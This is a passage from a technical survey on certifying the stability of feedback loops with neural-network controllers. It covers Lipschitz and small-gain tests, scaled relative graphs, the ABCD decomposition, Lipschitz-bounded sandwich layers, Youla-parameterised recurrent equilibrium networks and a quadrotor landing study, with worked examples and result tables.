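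The case study was a pole balanced on a cart. The controller was a ReLU network with 16 neurons in each hidden layer, and the disturbance was an error in the pole's measured angle. The plant is unstable without control, so Wang, Weng and Daniel moved a linear approximation of the network into the plant and bounded the remainder. They used the linearised equations of motion for the comparison.

The Lipschitz version of the test accepted measurement errors of up to 0.014 degrees. The box version accepted errors 5.3 times as large, about 0.07 degrees, while keeping the pole within 0.7 degrees of upright. The Lipschitz version's regional constant came from sampling, so it was only a lower bound. This favoured the Lipschitz version in the comparison, and it means that the 0.014-degree figure is not, strictly speaking, a certificate.

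Wang, Weng and Daniel probably go too far in concluding that the whole difference must come from the tighter description of the network. Some of the improvement may come from treating the measurements separately. The box test has separate limits for the cart's position and speed and for the pole's angle and angular speed, whereas the Lipschitz test takes the largest of the four numbers, whatever their units.

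The same experiment shows that simulating random errors can underestimate the worst case. Random measurement errors of up to 0.07 degrees moved the pole by at most about 0.07 degrees in a million steps. Errors of the same size, timed to excite the loop's resonance, moved it by 0.44 degrees.

Another experiment used a plant whose equations had to be learned from data. A linear model and a bound on its error were estimated from 100 short simulations of the nonlinear cart and pole. With these, the box test accepted nearly the same disturbances as with the true linearised model. The error bound came from resampling the data, so the certificate here holds with high probability rather than certainty.

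### Scaled relative graphs

The incremental gain depends only on the sizes of the input and output differences. A scaled relative graph also records the angle between these differences, whose cosine is their inner product divided by the product of their norms. Each pair of input signals gives a complex number and its conjugate. The number's magnitude is the size of the output difference divided by the size of the input difference, and its argument is the angle. The graph is the set of all these points, and the incremental gain is their largest distance from zero.

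Chaffey and colleagues use these graphs to test the stability of a loop whose plant and controller both have finite incremental gain. The engineer draws the graph of the controller and the graph of the plant's inverse, which maps the plant's output back to its input. The engineer then fills in the controller's graph so that it contains the vertical line between each point and its mirror image. If the two graphs stay at least r apart as the engineer scales the controller from almost zero to full strength, the loop's incremental gain is at most 1/r.

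For the plant in the running example, the inverse lies on a circle of radius 1 centred at −0.5, which crosses the real axis at −1.5 and 0.5. The controller −max(0, x) lies in the disc whose diameter runs from −1 to 0. This disc is inside the circle and stays 0.5 away from it as the controller is scaled down, so the loop's gain is at most 2, as before. The controller +max(0, x) fails the test because its disc, from 0 to 1, crosses the circle. Both controllers fail the gain test because it uses the whole disc of radius 1 around zero.

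In *Soft and Hard Scaled Relative Graphs for Nonlinear Feedback Stability*, Chen, Khong and Sepulchre (2025) remove the need to fill in the graph. They also extend the test to components without a finite gain, such as integrators, by comparing signals up to each finite time. In *Scaled Relative Graph Separation for Unbounded Nonlinear Systems*, Chen, Khong and Sepulchre (2026) handle integrators without cutting the signals off, but they need a stronger smoothness condition on the other component. They note that constructing the graph of a general system is difficult.

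These papers develop the theory for general nonlinear systems and don't focus on neural controllers. For a network with one input and one output, slope limits give a disc, which adds little to what loop shifting already provides. A network with several inputs and the same number of outputs could benefit more. A Lipschitz bound on f(x) − cx places the graph in a disc centred at c, so an engineer could compute this bound for several values of c and use the region where the discs overlap.

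### Matrices instead of a single gain

The September 2026 work of Wang, Seiler and colleagues keeps more of the connection between plant and network. In the gain test, the plant's LMI uses just one fact about the network, |δu|²/ℓ² − |δx|² ≤ 0. Wang and colleagues replace the left side with the general quadratic expression

Q = δxᵀY₁δx + 2 δxᵀY₃δu + δuᵀY₂δu,

where the matrices Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are unknowns. Choosing Y₁ = −I, Y₂ = I/ℓ² and Y₃ = 0 gives the gain test again. Other choices of Y₁ and Y₂ can treat some directions as more important than others, and a nonzero Y₃ describes whether the controller pushes with or against the state.

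The stability proof now has two parts. The plant has to satisfy

V(δx(k+1)) − V(δx(k)) − Q < 0,

and the network has to satisfy S + Q < 0, where S is the weighted sum of slope inequalities from LipSDP. Since S is nonnegative for every change the network can produce, Q can't be positive, and V must fall. Adding the two inequalities gives the full-network test. Wang and colleagues prove the converse as well: if the full-network test passes, some choice of Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ splits it into these two parts. The split itself loses nothing.

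The unshifted running example shows what Y₃ contributes. Take P = 10, a neuron weight of 10, and

Q = −δx² + 20 δx δu + 19 δu².

The controller is u = −z with z = max(0, x). Substituting δu = −δz, the network's inequality has the left side

20 δz(δx − δz) − δx² − 20 δx δz + 19 δz² = −δx² − δz²,

which is negative unless both changes are zero. The plant's inequality has the left side

10(0.5 δx + δu)² − 10 δx² − Q = −6.5 δx² − 10 δx δu − 9 δu²,

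and this is negative too. The test certifies a loop that the gain test rejects. The term 20 δx δu makes the difference, since it can keep Q at or below zero only if the controller's response opposes the change in state.

### The alternating algorithm

Splitting the test doesn't yet make it smaller, because the network's inequality still contains every neuron. Wang and colleagues therefore solve for the unknowns in groups. They call the method ABCD, for approximate block coordinate descent. Each round has three steps:

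1. Hold Y₁ fixed and run a fast Lipschitz estimator, such as ECLipsE or EP-LipSDP, on every layer except the last. This gives the neuron weights for those layers.
2. Hold Y₁ and those weights fixed, and solve a semidefinite program for P, Y₂, Y₃ and the neuron weights of the last layer.
3. Hold Y₂, Y₃ and all the neuron weights fixed, and solve another semidefinite program for P and Y₁.

The next round starts with the new Y₁. An estimator normally measures the network's input by its Euclidean length, which corresponds to Y₁ = −I. Existing software can use another Y₁ without changes if we rescale the input before running the estimator.

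Between the first two steps, the algorithm eliminates the first layer from the network's inequality, which keeps the semidefinite programs small. Once that layer's neuron weights are fixed, the algorithm substitutes the change in its neurons that makes the left side largest. This leaves an inequality of the same kind with one layer fewer, and the algorithm repeats the elimination until only the last two layers are left. ECLipsE uses the same recursion to pass from layer to layer. The new method also updates a second matrix at each layer, because Y₃ links the network's input directly to its output and the elimination must track that link.

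Each elimination is ordinary matrix arithmetic, so a deeper network takes longer to process but doesn't enlarge the LMIs. In the third step, the algorithm eliminates layers from the other end, which reduces the condition on the whole network to the requirement that Θ − Y₁ be positive definite, where Θ is a known matrix the same size as Y₁.

One of the test loops has a one-state plant and a network with 50 neurons per layer. At 60 layers, the full-network matrix has 3,004 rows, while the largest LMI has 104 rows in the new method and 54 in the gain test. At 5,000 layers, the full-network matrix would have 250,004 rows, but the largest LMIs in the other two methods would stay the same size. The reduction is much smaller for a shallow, wide network such as the docking spacecraft's, where the new method needs 262 rows instead of 518, again without thruster errors or disturbances.

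To measure progress, the algorithm relaxes the plant's inequality by an amount ν and makes ν as small as possible. A negative ν proves stability. The third step cannot increase ν, but the first step of the next round can, because the estimator searches for a small Lipschitz bound without considering ν. If ν is still not negative after a set number of rounds (ten in the experiments), the algorithm returns "unknown", although the full-network test might still pass.

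The same four researchers presented a precursor, *Scalable decomposition for stability analysis of feedback systems with high-dimensional neural network components*, at a 2025 IEEE conference. It covers the basic loop, in which the network's input is the plant's state and there are no uncertain components or external inputs. The 2026 version adds both, so it can bound the loop's gain as well as prove convergence.

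### How much the extra information helps

The table shows the certified upper bounds on the incremental gain. Each range runs from the best to the worst Lipschitz estimator that finished.

| Loop | Full-network test | Gain test | ABCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state plant, 60 layers | 6.41 | 7.14 to 9.16 | 6.46 to 7.71 |
| One-state plant, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.61 to 10.61 | 6.92 to 8.52 |
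| Five-state plant, 60 layers | 7.68 | 9.20 to 11.57 | 7.75 to 9.21 |
| Five-state plant, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 10.29 to 11.48 | 7.72 to 8.91 |
| Docking spacecraft | 1.15 | 1.79 to 2.10 | 1.23 to 1.48 |

EP-LipSDP was the best estimator in all three loops where it finished. With it, ABCD comes within 1% of the full-network bound for the two 60-layer networks and within 7% for the spacecraft. The matrices therefore recover most of what the gain test loses at the interface between plant and network.

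Describing the controller by more than one number doesn't always make up for a poor Lipschitz estimate. For the one-state plant with a 60-layer controller, the gain test with EP-LipSDP gives 7.14, which is better than the 7.71 from ABCD with ECLipsE-SN. For the spacecraft, ABCD with the worse estimator gives 1.48, which is better than the 1.79 from the gain test with the better estimator. This agrees with the earlier comparison of estimation loss and summary loss in these loops. An engineer with limited time can run the gain test with both a fast estimator and a slow, more accurate one. If the bound hardly changes, improvement is more likely to come from changing the interface.

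Memory limits which methods can be used on deep networks. Chordal-DeepSDP, an equivalent form of the full-network test that divides its matrix into small overlapping blocks, gave the same bounds and also ran out of memory at 80 layers. EP-LipSDP still worked at 100 layers but not at 5,000, where ECLipsE took more than an hour and only the estimators with explicit formulas finished. The best of these estimators, ECLipsE-GC, reduced the five-state plant's bound from 10.29 in the gain test to 7.72 in ABCD.

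Wang and colleagues report that ABCD takes about as long as the gain test, but their timings cover only one check at the final bound. To find that bound, they had to repeat the check while lowering the target gain to the nearest 0.01, so the total time is longer for every method.

In all of these loops, the gain test succeeded whenever its Lipschitz estimator finished. Looseness increased the certified gain, by up to 83% for the spacecraft, but never prevented certification. The experiments therefore don't show how often ABCD can certify a loop that the gain test rejects, although the running example proves that such loops exist.

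ABCD also can't certify a loop that the full-network test rejects, because every solution it finds also solves the full inequality. It therefore fails on the earlier loop in which a pair of ReLUs computes 0.6x.

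## Building controllers that satisfy the gain limit

Before training, engineers can compute the largest Lipschitz constant that the stability test allows, then train a network that can't exceed it instead of testing it afterward. Every controller tried during training then passes the test, as in Jin and Lavaei's method.

### Finding the largest tolerable ℓ

For a linear plant, the limit ℓ*, the reciprocal of the plant's gain, depends on how much of the controller the engineer fixes in advance. If the running plant already has the linear controller −cx, with c between −0.5 and 1.5, the network may have any Lipschitz constant below

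ℓ* = 1 − |0.5 − c|.

The limit is highest, at 1, for the earlier choice of c = 0.5.

Besides stability, the engineer can require a limit on the incremental gain from disturbance to state. With c = 0.5, this gain is at most 1/(1 − ℓ), so ℓ ≤ 0.75 keeps it at or below 4. The small-gain LMI of Wang and colleagues extends this calculation to larger plants. The engineer fixes the desired gain and raises ℓ until the LMI has no solution.

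Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, compute a Lipschitz limit for networks that control nonlinear plants whose parameters vary within known ranges. Their controller is u = Kx + π(x), where K is a matrix and π is a network with π(0) = 0. They search jointly for K, the Lipschitz limit for π, and a region of safe starting states. The function V = xᵀPx must decrease for every network within the limit and for every way the plant can depart from its linear model. They bound these departures with a solver that finds the range of each slope of the plant's equations over the region.

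The search starts with a limit of zero and a region containing only the equilibrium, where a linear controller is enough. Each round enlarges the limit and the region by a fixed step, then adjusts K while holding P fixed and P while holding K fixed. The algorithm stops when an adjustment fails or after a preset number of rounds.

In Talukder and Kumar's example, a two-state oscillator with parameters that vary by up to 5% and 10%, the search raised the limit by 1.1/20 in each of 20 rounds and returned 1.1. They call this limit maximal, but the loop may tolerate more, since no round failed and a larger step might have given a larger limit.

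### Keeping the network below the limit

The simplest way to discourage a large Lipschitz constant is to penalise it. Luo and colleagues describe a method by Yoshida and Miyato that adds the squared spectral norms of the weight matrices to the training objective. This usually lowers the Lipschitz bound, but the bound can still exceed a given limit if that improves performance enough.

Talukder and Kumar enforce the limit by rescaling the weights. After each update, they compute a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If the bound exceeds the limit, they multiply every weight by the same factor, chosen so that the product of the layers' norms falls to the limit. For example, if a two-layer network has a bound of 4.4 and the limit is 1.1, they halve every weight.

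Their trained network had five hidden tanh neurons and a bound of 0.82, well below the limit of 1.1. They measure vectors by their largest entry instead of their Euclidean length. The 0.82 is an overestimate because it multiplies the two layers' norms. Multiplying the absolute values of the published weight matrices before taking the norm gives a bound of 0.52. The limit therefore did little to constrain the final network. Over 40 simulations, the median performance score was 4.92% better than that of a linear–quadratic regulator, but the two controllers also had different linear parts, so the network may not account for all of the improvement.

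Spectral normalisation instead divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that every layer has a norm of 1. Multiplying the output by ℓ then gives the network a Lipschitz bound of ℓ. Miyato and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 to stabilise the training of image generators. Software often estimates the spectral norm by power iteration. Like the Lanczos estimates in EP-LipSDP, these estimates can be too low, so a certificate needs a final check here too.

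Spectral normalisation also excludes many networks that satisfy the limit, because it relies on the norm product. In the shifted running example, the limit is 1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute −a|x| only if the product of its layers' norms is at least 2a. Spectral normalisation with a bound of 1 therefore allows nothing steeper than −0.5|x|, although −0.9|x| also satisfies the limit.

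Some stability proofs also require the network to output zero at the equilibrium. Talukder and Kumar fix all biases at zero. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) instead subtracts the network's output at zero input from every output, which is less restrictive and leaves the Lipschitz bound unchanged.

### A layer that cannot exceed its bound

Sandwich layers, which Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester introduced in 2023, avoid the norm product. One layer computes

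g(x) = √2 AᵀΨ φ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where φ applies an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. This last condition gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

To prove it, take two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δz be the change in the neurons' outputs, and let s = ΨΔz. Multiplying each neuron's slope inequality by the square of its entry in Ψ and adding the results gives

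|s|² ≤ √2 sᵀBΔx.

The layer's output changes by √2 Aᵀs. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, the square of this change is

2|Aᵀs|² = 2|s|² − 2|Bᵀs|²
≤ 2√2 sᵀBΔx − 2|Bᵀs|²
= |Δx|² − |Δx − √2 Bᵀs|²
≤ |Δx|².

The output therefore never changes by more than the input does. A stack of such layers also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and multiplying both its input and its output by √ℓ gives a network with bound ℓ.

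For the running example, choose Ψ = I, b = 0, and columns A = (−1, −1)/√2 and B = (1, −1)/√2. The layer then computes −max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = −|x|. Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2, but the proof gives the exact Lipschitz constant of 1. With ℓ = 0.9, the network computes −0.9|x|, which spectral normalisation ruled out.

Training must preserve the condition on A and B. For any square matrix M, let S = M − Mᵀ. The Cayley transform (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹ is then orthogonal, meaning that its transpose is its inverse. A similar formula produces A and B that satisfy their condition, so the training algorithm can adjust M freely and every value it tries gives a valid layer.

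### Reinforcement learning with bounded networks

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tests how such limits affect learned controllers. In the first task, a motor with limited torque had to swing a pendulum up and balance it. An unconstrained network scored −153 and a network of sandwich layers with a Lipschitz bound of 4 scored −157, where higher is better. Under either a 0.1-second delay or a small measurement error designed to do the most damage, the bounded network kept the pendulum upright while the unconstrained network failed. Tightening the bound to 3 reduced performance even without disturbances.

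The second task was the Atari game Pong, played from screen images, with a best possible score of 21. Barbara and colleagues compared an unconstrained network with four kinds of bounded layers, at limits of 5, 10, 20, 60 and 100. The table shows some of the results, and its last two columns give the smallest perturbation that made the policy lose. "Cayley" refers to linear layers that the Cayley transform keeps orthogonal.

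| Layers | Limit on ℓ | Largest sensitivity found | Score | Random noise | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 24.7 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 9.8 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 |
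| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |

With a limit of 10, networks with spectral normalisation lost nearly every point, while those with sandwich layers scored almost as well as the unconstrained network and withstood targeted attacks more than ten times as large. The largest sensitivity found in the networks with spectral normalisation was only 2.78, far below the limit. Networks with Cayley layers came closer to their limit than those with sandwich layers but scored lower. Barbara and colleagues suggest that this is because sandwich layers can represent more functions. They say these layers cover every network that LipSDP, which gives the best known Lipschitz bound, certifies for a given ℓ.

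A lower limit didn't always make the policy more robust. The policy trained using spectral normalisation with a limit of 60 was easier to beat than the unconstrained network, probably because it barely won even without interference.

These experiments measure robustness and don't prove closed-loop stability. Barbara and colleagues never compare the limits with a plant's gain. An upright pendulum is also unstable without control, so the small-gain theorem couldn't certify the closed loop from a Lipschitz bound alone.

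Later work with Lipschitz-bounded policies often has other goals too. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) trains networks to imitate demonstrations and uses the Lipschitz bound to limit the reward lost to measurement errors. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier studies of humanoid robots mainly used Lipschitz constraints to reduce oscillations in their motion. For stochastic policies, researchers often impose these constraints through a penalty, which cannot guarantee the bound ℓ that a small-gain test needs.

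### Acting on prediction errors

The gain limit exists because the network's output returns to its input through the plant. The Youla parameterisation, which dates from the 1970s, removes this return path. In the running example, a controller that knows the plant's equation can predict the next state. Its prediction error is

e(k) = x(k) − 0.5x(k−1) − u(k−1) = d(k−1),

which depends only on the disturbance. Suppose the network acts on this error instead of the state, with u(k) = 100|e(k)|. The loop becomes

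x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 100|d(k−1)| + d(k).

Two trajectories with the same disturbance receive the same control inputs from step 1 on, so the gap between them halves at every step. With u = 100|x| instead, a state of 1 would jump to 100.5 and keep growing. A controller that acts on the prediction error makes the loop stable for any ℓ, but this one performs terribly because it can amplify disturbances by a factor of about 200.

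Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, apply the idea to linear plants whose state the controller can't measure in full. The controller first needs an observer, which estimates the state from the measurements y = Cx:

x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + H e(k), with e(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k).

The control input is u = −K x̂ + q(e), where q is the network. The matrices K and H are chosen so that A − BK and A − HC are stable. Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives

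x(k+1) − x̂(k+1) = (A − HC)(x(k) − x̂(k)) + disturbances.

Because the control input has cancelled, signals pass from the disturbance to the prediction error, then to the network, then to the plant, and never return to the network. If the network q has finite incremental gain ℓ, the gain of the whole loop is at most g₀ + g₁ℓg₂, where g₀, g₁ and g₂ are gains of stable linear systems. This bound is finite for every ℓ. The network may have memory, provided it is contracting, so that the effect of its initial state dies out.

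Wang, Barbara and colleagues prove that every controller that makes the loop contracting with finite incremental gain can be written in this form with a contracting q.

The system q is a recurrent equilibrium network (REN). It combines a linear system that serves as memory with a layer of neurons whose inputs may depend on one another's current outputs, so the layer's output is the solution of an equation, hence "equilibrium". As with sandwich layers, a formula turns any list of numbers into weights that make the network contracting with finite gain, so ordinary training methods apply.

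On a linearised model of a pole balanced on a cart, this controller performed best overall among those tested. With 140 neurons, each round of training took 0.18 seconds, compared with 36.8 seconds for an earlier method that solves a semidefinite program at each update.

Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, still use such programs but don't need an existing stabilising controller. After training changes the weights, they move the weights to the nearest point that satisfies a convex stability condition. Their method also covers plants with sector-bounded nonlinearities, and they prove convergence to one equilibrium.

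### Magnetic suspension and a rotary pendulum

*Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2023) extends the construction to nonlinear plants. Its theorem assumes that a base controller already makes the loop contracting with finite incremental gain, and that the observer has the same two properties. The observer must also reproduce the plant's motion exactly when it starts from the true state, which requires a perfect model, and there must be no unknown disturbances. The true trajectory is then one of the observer's trajectories, so the estimate converges to it regardless of the network's output. The network's input decays to zero, and all trajectories of the loop converge to each other.

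They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, an electromagnet had to hold a steel ball at a height of 5 centimetres, and the controller received measurements of the ball's position and the coil's current but not the ball's speed. In the second, a motor turned a horizontal arm to swing up and balance a pendulum attached to it, and the controller received only the angles of the arm and the pendulum.

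The baseline was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, which acted directly on the measurements and had no stability guarantee. The REN achieved a lower cost on the magnet, and the LSTM did slightly better on the pendulum. The best controllers matched nonlinear model predictive control.

Barbara and colleagues also gave some RENs a Lipschitz limit, from 250 to 2,000 for the magnet and from 25 to 200 for the pendulum. Stability didn't require these limits, and their only purpose was to make the controllers less sensitive to measurement errors. Tighter limits worsened performance but generally made the controllers more robust, although the pendulum controller with a limit of 25 was less robust than some with looser limits.

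The simulations didn't fully satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Both included random noise, which counts as an unknown disturbance. The pendulum's base controller also switches between swinging up and balancing, so it probably doesn't make the loop contracting everywhere.

### When the gain limit returns

Unknown disturbances can destroy contraction if the plant is nonlinear and the controller can't measure the full state. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, give an example with the plant x(k+1) = 0.5|x(k)| + u(k) + d(k). The observer simulates the same equation without the disturbance and never corrects its estimate. The network is

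u = min(2.5 − 5e, 0), with e = x − x̂.

With d held at 2, the state settles at about −1.44 if it starts at 0 and the estimate starts at −1. If the state starts at −1 and the estimate at 0, the state cycles forever through about 6.31, −0.92 and −9.33. The absolute value causes this dependence on the starting values. In a linear plant, the control input cancels from the prediction error, but here the change in the error depends on |x| − |x̂|, which the control input affects, so the network's output can again influence its input.

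In this example, the problem disappears if the controller restarts each prediction from the measured state, because the error then equals the disturbance. When the state can't be measured, Barbara and colleagues prove the weaker property that the gap between two trajectories with the same known inputs and disturbances eventually stays below a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. Recovering full contraction again requires the small-gain condition, which here means that the network's Lipschitz constant times the incremental gain from its output back to the prediction error must be below one.

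An inaccurate model has the same effect. Suppose the running plant is really x(k+1) = 0.6x(k) + u(k), but the controller still predicts with 0.5. Without disturbances, the prediction error is 0.1x(k−1). The gain from u to x is 2.5, so the gain from u to the prediction error is 0.25, and the network must have ℓ below 4. If the network acted directly on the state, it would need ℓ below 0.4, so in this example the Youla construction raises the limit on ℓ tenfold even with an imperfect model.

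### A quadrotor landing and the cost of a low limit

Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-ESO*, use an explicit small-gain condition for a quadrotor that lands through the turbulence its own rotors create near the ground. A network predicts the disturbance from the position, velocity and previous command. An observer estimates whatever the network misses, and the controller cancels the sum of the two. The network's input depends on the vehicle's motion, so it is part of a feedback loop. The stability proof requires

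λ₁ > δ₁ + aℓ² and λ₂ > δ₂ + bℓ + c.

Here λ₁ and λ₂ measure how strongly the controller and the observer reduce their own errors, and the other constants are positive and don't depend on the network. A steeper network therefore needs a stronger controller and observer. The proof also assumes that the true disturbance and the control input change at limited rates. It shows that the errors stay bounded, but not that they vanish.

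Zhang and colleagues enforced the limit with spectral normalisation and measured the height error in flight. They trained the network over flat ground and also tested it with a sloping surface near the landing zone. The table gives the mean error in centimetres.

| | Observer alone | ℓ ≤ 0.2 | ℓ ≤ 0.5 | ℓ ≤ 1 | ℓ ≤ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 1.84 | 2.73 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 1.43 |
| Near a slope | 0.66 | 1.69 | 0.63 | 1.53 | 2.59 |

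The best limit was 1 in familiar conditions and 0.5 in unfamiliar ones. With a limit of 0.2 the network couldn't fit the disturbance, and with a limit of 2 it was too sensitive to noise. The comparison is rough, because most of the errors above 1 centimetre had standard deviations of about 2 centimetres. The flights don't show where the small-gain condition fails. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing ℓ for accuracy and robustness first, then tuning the controller and observer to suit it. They rescale the network's inputs and outputs, so the ℓ in the proof has to include those scale factors as well as the limit used in training.

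A low limit can hurt performance by excluding every good controller. This probably happened with the pendulum at a limit of 3, since the best swing-up policy switches sharply between pushing left and right. The method of enforcing the limit can also exclude good controllers that satisfy it, as spectral normalisation did in Pong. If a bounded network performs badly, a more expressive layer is therefore worth trying before a higher ℓ, which may violate the small-gain condition.
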